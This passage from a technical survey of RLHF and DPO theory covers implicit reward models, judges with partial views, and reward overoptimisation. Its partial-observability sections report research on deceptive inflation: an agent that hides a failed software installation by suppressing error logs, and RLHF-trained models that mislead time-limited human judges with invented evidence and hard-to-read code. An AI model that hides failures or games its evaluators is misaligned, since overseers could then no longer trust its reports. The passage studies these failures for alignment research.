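| DPO, nearly all comparisons between first and third | 0.100 | 36.7%, 30.1%, 33.2% | 1.968 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each comparison | −0.043 | 31.9%, 34.8%, 33.3% | 2.014 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.053 | 31.6%, 35.1%, 33.3% | 2.018 |
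| RLHF with the true reward and a free policy | – | 33.2%, 36.7%, 30.1% | 2.067 |

When nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO makes the best response less likely and lowers the average reward. This happens even though the comparisons are accurate and unlimited in number, and the optimiser finds the exact minimum of the loss.

RLHF avoids this because its reward model can learn all three scores separately, so with unlimited data the uneven counts don't matter. RLHF with the true reward also cannot end with a lower average reward than it started with. The starting policy has a KL penalty of zero, so a policy with a lower average reward would have a lower value of reward minus penalty and could not be the optimum.

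The losses in the table look small because a β of 10 keeps the policy close to its starting point. The proof by Gopalan and colleagues assumes a large β, but the implicit gaps in this example are proportional to θ at any β. With β = 1 and the same uneven comparisons, DPO reaches θ = 1 and an average reward of 1.85, while RLHF reaches about θ = −1 and an average of 2.42.

The example needs very uneven data. If the other two comparisons are equally common, DPO moves the policy in the wrong direction only when comparisons of the first and third responses make up more than about 65 per cent of the data. Sampling both responses in each pair from the starting policy would produce all three comparisons equally often, and DPO would then improve the policy. More generally, when pairs come from the reference policy, β is large and the true gaps are small, the DPO loss is nearly a squared error in the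 gaps, and its minimum is almost the same as the RLHF solution. Engineers have no such guarantee when they use preference datasets taken from elsewhere.

Gopalan and colleagues prove more generally that DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that a network's policies can express. It finds the reward in that set whose predicted preference probabilities are closest to the true ones, as measured by a KL divergence that weights each pair by how often people compared it. If the true reward is in the set, the comparison counts don't matter as long as the comparisons link all the responses. If it isn't, different counts can lead to different policies.

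### Which reward errors a restricted policy ignores

When β is large, the policy stays close to its starting point, and the RLHF solution is approximately

θ* = θ₀ + (1/β) · F⁻¹g

Here g is the gradient of the average reward at the starting parameters θ₀, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the KL divergence grows as the parameters move. The formula is a step of the natural policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning. In the three-response example, g is (2 − 3)/3 = −1/3 and F is 2/3, which gives θ = −0.05, close to the exact value of −0.053.

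The reward enters this formula only through g, so changing the reward without changing g leaves the policy the same. If the policy can take any form, the only such changes are prompt-dependent offsets, but a restricted policy allows many more. In the example, g depends only on the difference between the first two rewards, so the third can take any value. Rewards of (2, 3, 1), (2, 3, 2) and (−0.5, 0.5, 0) all lead to θ = −0.05. A network with d parameters has a gradient of d numbers, so near the starting point the policy depends on at most d numbers computed from the reward, even though the reward has a separate value for every pair of prompt and response.

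This tolerance holds only near the starting point. With β = 1, the policy moves further, and rewards that were equivalent at a large β give different results in the three-response example. Rewards of (−0.5, 0.5, 0) lead to θ = −0.5, but the true rewards of (2, 3, 1) lead to a θ of about −1. A reward error that has no effect early in training can therefore affect the policy later.

AuxDPO, proposed by Gopalan and colleagues, uses these larger classes to repair DPO. It adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the data, and allows only adjustments that leave g unchanged. In the example, the first two responses must get the same adjustment, and the third can get any. The adjusted rewards can then match all three true gaps. Because the adjustments cannot affect the gap between the first and second responses, θ alone must account for that gap, so θ is −0.05 regardless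 of the comparison counts. After training, engineers discard the adjustments and keep the policy.

Engineers cannot enforce the restriction exactly in a large network because the full matrix of gradients is too big. Gopalan and colleagues replace it with a penalty computed on each batch of data, so their proof doesn't fully cover the version they tested. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on two kinds of data and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions.

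| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback (general chat) | Trained on part of MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

Gopalan and colleagues also tested how often three models gave the chosen response a higher score than the rejected one, on two benchmarks and with both kinds of training data. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all 12 cases, although IPO did better than AuxDPO in one. AuxDPO had a clear advantage when training adjusted only the last layer or a small adapter, as the theory would suggest, since those policies are the most restricted. But they didn't compare AuxDPO with two-stage RLHF, so the results don't establish that AuxDPO gets closer to the RLHF solution.

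### Does the reference policy have to agree with people?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, describe a different failure, which would affect even a model that could represent every policy. They argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the RLHF-optimal policy assigns a higher probability to the response people prefer than to the other one. The KL penalty can prevent this when the reference policy strongly favours the wrong response. In that case, they say, DPO optimises for an advantage over the reference policy instead of agreement with people.

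Suppose there are only two responses, and the reference policy gives the better one a probability of 10 per cent and the worse one 90 per cent. Their true rewards differ by 1, and β is 1. The exact RLHF solution multiplies the better response's odds of 1 to 9 by e, which raises its probability to 23 per cent. This optimal policy still favours the worse response, so the condition fails.

DPO nevertheless finds the same policy. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people choose the better response 73 per cent of the time. With unlimited comparisons, the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by log(0.73/0.27) = 1. DPO therefore also multiplies the odds of the better response by e, which brings its probability to 23 per cent. The equation that links the reward to π* holds whichever response is more likely under the reference policy, so the condition is not necessary for equivalence.

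The gap that Yang and colleagues describe can appear when the labels are finite and one-sided, but it comes from giving RLHF the true reward and DPO only the labels. If the data contain a single comparison, which the better response won, the DPO loss keeps falling as that response becomes more likely. Without early stopping or some other limit, its probability approaches 100 per cent, while RLHF with the true reward stops at 23 per cent. A reward model fitted to the same comparison would also keep moving the two responses' scores further apart, and RLHF with that reward model would raise the probability as far as DPO does.

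Yang and colleagues also argue that weak gradients can trap DPO at a policy that favours the worse response. At the start of training, however, the weight on each comparison is one half, whichever response the reference policy favours. The weight falls only as the implicit reward predicts the label more confidently. Progress may then be slow, but that doesn't mean DPO has a different objective.

But the outcome that worries them is common in practice. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with different values of β. They checked how often the implicit reward ranked pairs of responses correctly and how often the policy gave the better response a higher probability. The last column scores the quality of the model's answers on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark.

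| β | Implicit reward ranks the pair correctly | Policy ranks the pair correctly | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 50.0% | 43.5% | 7.6 |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 14.0 |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 16.3 |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 12.4 |

At β = 0.1, the policy favoured the worse response about half the time, even though its implicit reward was usually right. This behaviour is optimal under the KL-penalised objective when the reference policy has the wrong preferences, so RLHF with the same β would not avoid it. Lowering β made the policy agree with the labels more often, but at 0.005 its answers got worse, and a second model, Tulu 2, degenerated altogether. Yang and colleagues propose an extra constraint that makes the policy favour the response people prefer. This constraint may be useful, but it changes the goal of RLHF, and DPO does not need it to match RLHF.

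### Why RLHF may still do better

If engineers build the reward model and the policy from the same network, it isn't obvious why training in two stages should help. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that two-stage training and DPO give the same policy if the reward model and DPO's implicit reward can express the same set of functions, both stages reach their exact optimum, and the network can represent DPO's best policy. The proof works for any dataset, however small or uneven, because fitting the same data with the same set of functions gives the same reward. The second stage can then reach the policy that has this implicit reward.

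In the three-response example, RLHF did better than DPO because its reward model could express scores that the policy could not. If we restrict the reward model to the scores the policy can express, which have the form (u, −u, 0), comparisons of the first and third responses give u = 1. RLHF then makes the same mistake as DPO and ends at θ = 0.1.

Swamy and colleagues then trained Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, under conditions as close as possible to those of the theorem. They trained one group of policies directly on human comparisons with DPO. For the other group, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, used it to rank 25 sampled summaries of each post, and then trained the policy with DPO on the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries. GPT-4o consistently preferred the summaries from the second method. The difference in win rate stayed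 at about 10 to 12 percentage points when the researchers used less preference data.

The extra samples contain no new information about what people want, because the reward model learned only from the original comparisons. Swamy and colleagues tested several other explanations. Both methods used the same optimiser and the same form of KL penalty, so neither explains the difference. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the second stage barely helped, which counts against the idea that redundant samples make the optimisation easier. The reward model also improved a DPO-trained policy when all the training comparisons came from one narrow source.

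They favour the explanation that a reward is easier to learn than a policy. To judge a route through a maze, one need only check that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy must specify which way to turn in every cell. If a simple reward explains the comparisons, a reward model may learn it from limited data. The second stage then searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches all policies. DPO's task is harder because a language model's outputs at each token act as Q-values, which must account for everything that could follow.

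This explanation predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, which leave little to plan, and the second stage improved the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. They also tried a reward that measures overlap with a particular human-written summary. A model would have to know that summary to compute the reward, and could then simply write it. The second stage gave no improvement here, although another pass of ordinary DPO did, so the policy still had room to improve.

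These tests support the explanation but don't rule out others, since very short summaries also leave less room for any method to improve. The experiments sampled summaries only once, before the second stage began, so they are weaker evidence about algorithms that keep sampling as the policy changes. Under this explanation, the advantage comes from limited data and should disappear with unlimited comparisons, whereas DPO fails in the three-response example however much data there is.

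### Implicit and explicit reward models

A policy trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model, with its implicit reward as the score. An explicit reward model instead computes the score from the network's internal summary of the text. The two can generalise differently when data is limited, though the theory gives no reason to expect different results if both can express the true reward and have unlimited data.

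Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit and implicit reward models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new examples from the training dataset, neither was clearly better, and the explicit model did better in 52 per cent of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model did better in more than 90 per cent. The implicit model's accuracy was 3 per cent lower on average and 7 per cent lower at most.

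This difference affected the policies trained on the scores. Lin and colleagues started from a DPO-trained model that won 10.1 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4, and trained it for two more rounds on its own responses. The win rate rose to 13.9 per cent when an explicit reward model ranked the responses, but only to 11.1 per cent when the implicit reward was used.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace much of the difference between explicit and implicit reward models to the implicit model's greater reliance on the exact words in a response. When an explicit reward model learns that one response is better than another, it also raises the scores of responses it represents similarly, even if they use different words. An implicit reward is a sum of log-probabilities of particular tokens. Raising the probability of one wording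 can lower that of a paraphrase, because the two compete for probability in the same contexts.

They prove this for a simple case in which each training response is a single token and training changes only the network's output layer. That layer has a separate row of numbers for each token. Each comparison changes only the rows of the two tokens compared, so the implicit reward never learns to distinguish between two tokens absent from the data. Its accuracy on such pairs stays at exactly 50 per cent, like that of a table with no entries for them. An explicit reward model can rank the same pairs correctly if the internal summaries are good enough.

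Longer responses can make the implicit reward worse than chance. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both kinds were always right on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit ones were right only about 2 per cent of the time.

In more realistic tests, they trained six language models on either general chat or mathematics. The table gives average accuracy. "Different wording" includes paraphrases and translations for the chat models, and another set of problems for the mathematics models. "Different subject" means mathematics and code for the chat models, and chat and code for the mathematics models.

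| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Different wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Different subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Different subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models did better than the explicit ones when the chat models moved to a new subject. This partly conflicts with Lin and colleagues, who found the explicit models ahead on nearly all unfamiliar data but not on new examples from the training dataset. Their two kinds of model had different training schedules, which may explain some of the disagreement. Reliance on wording cannot fully explain the differences between implicit and explicit models, since it doesn't account for the implicit models' success on new subjects.

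Razin and colleagues also challenge part of the explanation that Swamy and colleagues favour. If implicit reward models were less accurate because writing a good response is harder than judging one, they should do badly on problems where the difference is extreme. One such problem is finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network of points that visits each one exactly once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be very hard in general. A 1-billion-parameter model trained as an implicit reward model could not produce a single correct route, but it distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 98.0 per cent for an explicit reward model.

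An implicit reward can judge routes correctly even when the model rarely finds a correct one, because it measures how much a response's probability has changed since the start of training. With β = 1, scoring every correct route 1 point above every incorrect one requires raising the total probability of correct routes by a factor of at most 2.7. A model that originally found a correct route once in a trillion attempts could therefore judge routes perfectly and still find one less than three times in a trillion. The difficulty of writing correct responses might still explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge, but it doesn't explain why implicit rewards are often less accurate.

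## When the human judge sees only part of what happened

Partial observability can affect the policy or the judge. A policy that observes too little can often use everything it has observed so far as its state, as a language model already does with the text so far. This doesn't help when the judge sees too little, because the comparisons then reflect what the judge believes happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a case from 2017 in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball. More comparisons from the same camera angle would not have corrected the mistake.

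### What standard RLHF learns from a partial view

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem in a finite environment. The policy sees the full state, but the judge sees only observations, such as a log file. The judge uses these to form a belief, which assigns a probability to each trajectory that might have happened. The judge then compares the expected returns under that belief, with the usual Bradley–Terry noise.

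Standard RLHF assumes that the judge sees everything, in which case unlimited comparisons fix every trajectory's return up to a constant, and therefore the optimal policy. If each trajectory always produces the same observations, RLHF with a partial view learns an apparent return instead:

G_obs(trajectory) = the average of G over the trajectories that the judge considers possible, given what the judge saw

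A policy's true value J is the average of G over its trajectories, and its apparent value J_obs is the average of G_obs over the same trajectories. Training then maximises J_obs. Lang and colleagues extend the argument to DPO.

The judge can't always fix this by choosing different labels. Suppose an agent can do a job properly, fake it or decline it. A faked job looks the same as a real one, but a proper attempt sometimes fails and then looks the same as declining. If the judge rates finished jobs above declined ones, faking is the best policy because it never fails. If the judge rates declining higher, the agent should decline. No set of labels makes a proper attempt the single best policy.

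### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues classify failures by how the judge misjudges a trajectory. The overestimation error is the amount by which the trajectory's apparent return exceeds its true return, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Each error is zero otherwise. E⁺ and E⁻ are a policy's average overestimation and underestimation errors, respectively.

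- A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if it has a higher E⁺ and a higher apparent value.
- It shows overjustification if it has a lower E⁻ and a lower true value.

Deceptive inflation makes the agent look better by misleading the judge, though the definition does not require intent. In overjustification, the agent gives up too much to provide the judge with accurate information. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, when 15 minutes would have left time to plan the next steps.

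They prove that if the policy that RLHF prefers is not truly optimal, and no truly optimal policy looks best to the judge, then RLHF's policy must show at least one of the two faults relative to a truly optimal one. The proof starts from an identity. On every trajectory, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals the apparent return minus the true return. Averaging over trajectories gives, for any policy,

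E⁺ − E⁻ = J_obs − J

RLHF's policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the optimal policy, so J_obs − J is larger for RLHF's policy. This difference equals E⁺ − E⁻, so RLHF's policy must have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. A higher E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

This argument applies to any two policies where one looks better to the human judge but is actually worse, including two settings of the same neural network. It doesn't require a table or a policy that can take any form. But it doesn't show how large the loss is or how often training leads to such a policy.

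### Hiding a failed installation

Lang and colleagues illustrate both faults with an agent that installs software while a judge reads the log. The agent first installs graphics drivers, which earns a reward of 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package that needs the drivers. Success adds 10 to the reward and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add a command that suppresses error messages, and a failure hidden this way subtracts 6.

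If a log mentions only the drivers, the agent may have stopped, for a return of 1, or hidden a failure, for a return of 1 − 6 = −5. The table shows two cases, which differ in the chance that CUDA installs successfully and in how strongly the judge suspects a hidden failure after seeing such a log.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Apparent value | True value (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Apparent value |
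|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA with a normal log | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the judge values the ambiguous log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. An agent that hides errors gets 11 half the time and appears to get −2 the other half, which averages 4.5. RLHF therefore trains it to hide errors, although a normal log is better. This is deceptive inflation, because each hidden failure appears to be worth 3 more than it is. RLHF favors hiding errors unless the judge's suspicion exceeds five sixths, which would make the ambiguous log look worse than a visible failure, worth −4.

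In the second case, the judge is suspicious enough, but the installation is unlikely to work and the agent should stop. Stopping looks very bad to the judge because it produces the same log as a hidden failure. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to attempt the installation openly. This behavior, called overjustification, loses 3.5 on average compared with stopping.

Both faults can occur together, as in another example where an agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a package that prints nothing when it succeeds. Success is worth 5 and a visible failure is worth −1. A detailed log would prove success, but the judge dislikes reading it, so a logged success is worth only 4. With a 50 per cent chance of success, a quiet installation is worth 2 on average, a logged one 1.5 and skipping NumPy 0. If the judge is 90 per cent sure that silence means success, skipping looks worth 4.5, and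 RLHF chooses it. The judge overestimates this policy, and the agent avoids quiet successes that the judge would have underrated, so the policy meets both definitions. If the judge is only 10 per cent sure, RLHF chooses the detailed log.

The faults would disappear if the judge always knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly, because apparent and true values would then be equal. A judge who knew that the CUDA agent always hid errors would read the ambiguous log as a failure and correctly value hiding at 3. But the judge's beliefs would have to change whenever the policy did, and a reward model continues to reflect the beliefs behind its training comparisons.

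### If the learner knows what the judge believes

Lang and colleagues then ask whether a learner could correct for the judge's partial view if it knew the judge's beliefs exactly. Those beliefs can be written as a matrix B, with a row for each possible set of observations and a column for each trajectory. Multiplying B by the list of true returns gives the expected return the judge assigns to each set of observations. Unlimited comparisons determine these expected returns up to a constant.

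The remaining ambiguity consists of changes to the returns that B sends to zero. They raise the return of some trajectories and lower that of others, so that the average is unchanged for everything the judge might see. The changes must also be possible with rewards attached to individual states. In symbols, the true return G can be confused with G + G′ + c, where c is a constant and G′ belongs to

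ker B ∩ im Γ

Here ker B is the set of return functions that B sends to zero, and im Γ is the set of return functions that state rewards can produce.

The CUDA example contains such an ambiguity, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the judge considers the two possibilities equally likely, the comparisons show only that their rewards average 10. Rewards of −90 for success without suppression and 110 for success with it would fit the comparisons just as well. An agent trained on these rewards would suppress errors, even though the learner's model of the judge was perfect.

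Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best, because it changes the returns of trajectories from the same starting state by different amounts. It can also make a method that models the judge's uncertainty do worse than standard RLHF. Suppose three actions have true rewards of 1, 1 and 2, and the judge cannot distinguish the first two. Standard RLHF assigns both a reward of 1 and correctly chooses the third. The method that models uncertainty might infer rewards of 5, −3 and 2, which fit the same comparisons, and choose the first.

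In the NumPy example, the ambiguity disappears. The judge confuses a quiet success with stopping after Python, but the states involved in stopping also occur in trajectories with unambiguous logs. Those logs determine the return from stopping, and the return from a quiet success then follows from the average.

Text generation does not allow this kind of cross-checking. If the state contains the whole history, each complete trajectory ends in a different state, so rewards on states can give the trajectories any set of returns. The ambiguity therefore remains whenever two trajectories always look identical to the judge. Treating the history as the state helps the policy, but it removes the structure that resolved the NumPy case. A neural reward model might restore some structure by giving similar histories similar scores, but we can't tell from the comparisons whether it does so correctly.

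### How accurate the assumed beliefs must be

Nobody knows a judge's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if the ambiguity vanishes and the error in B is at most ρ, for a small enough ρ, the error in the inferred returns is at most

ρ · ‖G‖ · Q

where ‖G‖ is the size of the true returns and Q depends on B. A small error in the beliefs therefore causes at most a proportionally small error in each policy's value, but Q can be very large when B is close to being ambiguous.

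Suppose two outcomes are worth −1 and 2, and the judge learns which one happened from a report that is right two thirds of the time. If the judge considers the outcomes equally likely beforehand, a report of the worse outcome looks worth 0 and a report of the better one looks worth 1. A learner that knows how much the judge relies on the reports can multiply this apparent gap in value by 3 to recover the true one. If it wrongly assumes the reports are 70 per cent accurate, it infers a gap of 2.5, a modest error. But if the reports are right only 51 per cent of the time and the learner assumes 52, it infers a gap of 1.5 instead of 3. If it assumed 49 per cent, it would infer the opposite preference.

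Lang and colleagues tested belief-aware learning on their two software examples with a simulated judge. They fitted a table of state rewards to exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of trajectories and then computed the optimal policy. They ran each test ten times and got the same policy every time.

| Task | Chance of success | Judge's belief about an ambiguous log | Standard RLHF | Belief-aware learning | Truly optimal |
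|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% sure of a hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Normal log |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% sure of a hidden failure | Normal log | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% sure of a quiet success | Stops | Quiet installation | Quiet installation |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% sure of a quiet success | Detailed log | Quiet installation | Quiet installation |

Belief-aware learning found the optimum in three of the four cases where the standard method failed. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that the success in the second row was luck, because the comparisons also fit other rewards. These experiments confirm the algebra under ideal conditions, with a table of rewards, no sampling error and beliefs the researchers chose. They do not test whether anyone could specify a real person's beliefs.

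### Describing beliefs by features

Lang and Forré describe a judge's beliefs by features, such as whether a program is simple or contains a security vulnerability, because a real judge does not assign probabilities to every possible history of a computer. Each trajectory has a true strength for each feature, and the judge forms a belief about each strength after seeing the observations. The return is a weighted sum of the true strengths, and the judge's feedback applies the same weights to the believed strengths. This also covers judges who see everything but cannot evaluate it, such as someone who reads a whole proof but cannot tell whether it is correct.

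Suppose that working code adds 1 to a program's score and a vulnerability subtracts 10. A judge overlooks the vulnerability in a working program and rates it 1. If the judge never notices a vulnerability in any program, the feedback contains no information about how vulnerabilities affect the score, and a learner could infer that they are good. One more working program is enough to prevent this if it has a vulnerability that the judge notices. The judge rates that program −9, so the learner can infer that a vulnerability subtracts 10 and correct the first program's score from 1 to −9, even though the judge never changed their mind about it.

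In general, the ambiguity disappears if every trajectory's true features are a weighted sum of the features the judge believed were present in the examples. The judge therefore doesn't have to be right about every case, as long as they recognise each relevant feature in some cases.

But the method requires the learner to know which features matter, how strongly each is present in every trajectory, and what the judge believes about each observation. In the example, the judge's feedback shows only how bad vulnerabilities are, and something else has to detect the vulnerability in the first program and determine that the judge missed it.

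Lang and Forré relax this requirement by allowing any model of beliefs that "covers" the true one, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of returns and feedback that the true one can. A model covers the true one if a linear translation from its features to the person's features also reproduces the person's beliefs. As a preliminary proposal for future empirical work, they suggest taking the belief model's features from the internal representations of large pretrained models, since interpretability researchers have found linear maps from those representations to concepts that people recognise. A richer set of features is more likely to cover the person's beliefs, but it leaves at least as much ambiguity and may need many more examples to resolve it.

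### Judges with too little time

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows a similar problem in an experiment with real people and language models. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks whose answers they could check. In QuALITY, a model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chooses between two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. In APPS, it writes a program that must pass a set of tests, 34 on average.

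For QuALITY, they used two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments for this task, and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For APPS, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own. They then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each QuALITY answer and 10 programming students ten minutes to judge each program. The judges did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

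| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Share of wrong outputs that judges approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. The identity from Lang and colleagues applies if we give each output a true score of 1 when it is correct and 0 when it is wrong, and an apparent score of 1 when it is approved and 0 when it is rejected. E⁺ is then the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved, and E⁻ is the share that are right but rejected. If correctness did not change, the figures in the table imply that E⁺ rose by about 11, 8 and 14 percentage points. Approval also rose, so all three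 trained models meet the definition of deceptive inflation relative to the models before RLHF.

Inattention alone does not explain the judges' mistakes, since they spent slightly longer on programs from the RLHF-trained model (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Incorrect programs from the original model usually failed the judge's first test, while some from the trained model passed every test the judge wrote. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. On QuALITY, the trained models made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence.

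Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled judges far less often. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't explain the result.

The programming task is the closest match to the theory. A reward based on two tests is the same for a correct program and one that fails only the other tests, just as the judge in the CUDA example couldn't tell stopping from a hidden failure. The QuALITY results are weaker evidence about limited judges, because the people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit. Errors in the reward model may also have contributed to those results. The experiment didn't measure overjustification or test whether modelling the judges' beliefs would have helped.

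### Differences that are hard to notice

Close votes are ambiguous when judges have limited attention. Two answers may split the votes because they are almost equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that few people notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models both cases by making the log-odds of preferring one answer equal to

η + β · Δ

where Δ is the difference in reward that the judge would find after careful thought, β is the attention given to this comparison, and η is a bias, such as a liking for familiar formats. The votes reveal only the total. If η and β can vary freely between pairs, any set of rewards fits any set of votes, however many there are. Even without bias, the votes reveal at most the order of the answers and not the size of the differences.

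Uneven attention can also make a reward model rank outcomes in the wrong order. Suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the advantage of A over C is hard to see. Judges prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, A to C 60 per cent and B to C 88 per cent. Most judgments are correct for every pair, but B wins 64 per cent of its comparisons on average and A only 60 per cent, so a Bradley–Terry model trained equally on all three pairs scores B highest. Disagreement between judges caused the same reversal earlier, but here a single judge whose attention varies is enough to cause it.

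The learner also needs more labels when the judge is less attentive. Suppose one answer is better by 1, and the learner wants at most a 5 per cent chance of choosing the wrong one. Even if it knows how attentive the judge is, it needs at least 4 labels when β is 1 and 325 when β is 0.1, according to Xing's lower bound. If β is zero, no number of labels is enough.

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of language models. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds for A over B and for B over C must add up to the log-odds for A over C. Departures from this rule accounted for 4.2 per cent of the total variation in log-odds, compared with 2.5 per cent expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). The estimated excess was largest for coding prompts, where checking an answer may take more attention.

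This is weak evidence for the attention model, because combining different voters and prompts can produce the same pattern. It also shows that a single score per model fitted these votes quite well. We can't tell from the votes how much of the excess comes from attention, so Xing recommends experiments that vary how much time, information and AI assistance judges have.

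## What experiments with trained reward models show

In the idealised theory, a reward model that fits unlimited comparisons exactly leads to the best policy. A trained reward model fits held-out comparisons only approximately, so we need experiments to find out whether a better fit gives a better policy. A better fit can fail to improve the policy in at least three ways. The policy may produce responses unlike any in the data. The reward model may make its mistakes on the responses that training favours, even when they are similar to those in the data. Or the reward may be correct but differ so little between the policy's responses that the policy hardly learns from it.

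### Replacing people with a larger reward model

Asking people to judge a policy at every stage of training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained "proxy" models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

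The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. This is called over-optimisation. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed these curves:

Best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here β is a fitted constant, not the weight of the KL penalty. The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly it shrinks. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, and would return to its starting value at d = 5. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

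The exact shape of the curve is less certain for other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning curve to results from DPO and similar methods. The curve fits the relation between d and GPT-4-judged win rates well, but a quadratic in d fits about equally well.

Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that a better fit helps. Proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons seemed to withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. When trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance.

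This design tests the premise of unlimited data while keeping the judge ideal. The gold model sees the whole response, applies one standard and always prefers the response it scores higher. Such labels contain less information about the size of the gaps between scores than noisy ones would, as the earlier results on judges who never err imply. The experiment can't show what happens when human judges are mistaken about what they want or what they saw. The gold and proxy models also share an architecture, so they may share errors that this design can't detect.

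### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model each response's true reward as an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a learner has M comparisons and the policy may move a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward is at most

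σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

One limit comes from the distance K that the policy moves, which caps its gain at σ√(2K) even with a perfect reward. The other comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the learner knows nothing about the rest, so it can do no better than choose the best relevant response it has seen. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly with the number of draws. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only 40 per cent. The formula also suggests letting K grow with log(pM), since the data can't support any further gain from moving beyond that.

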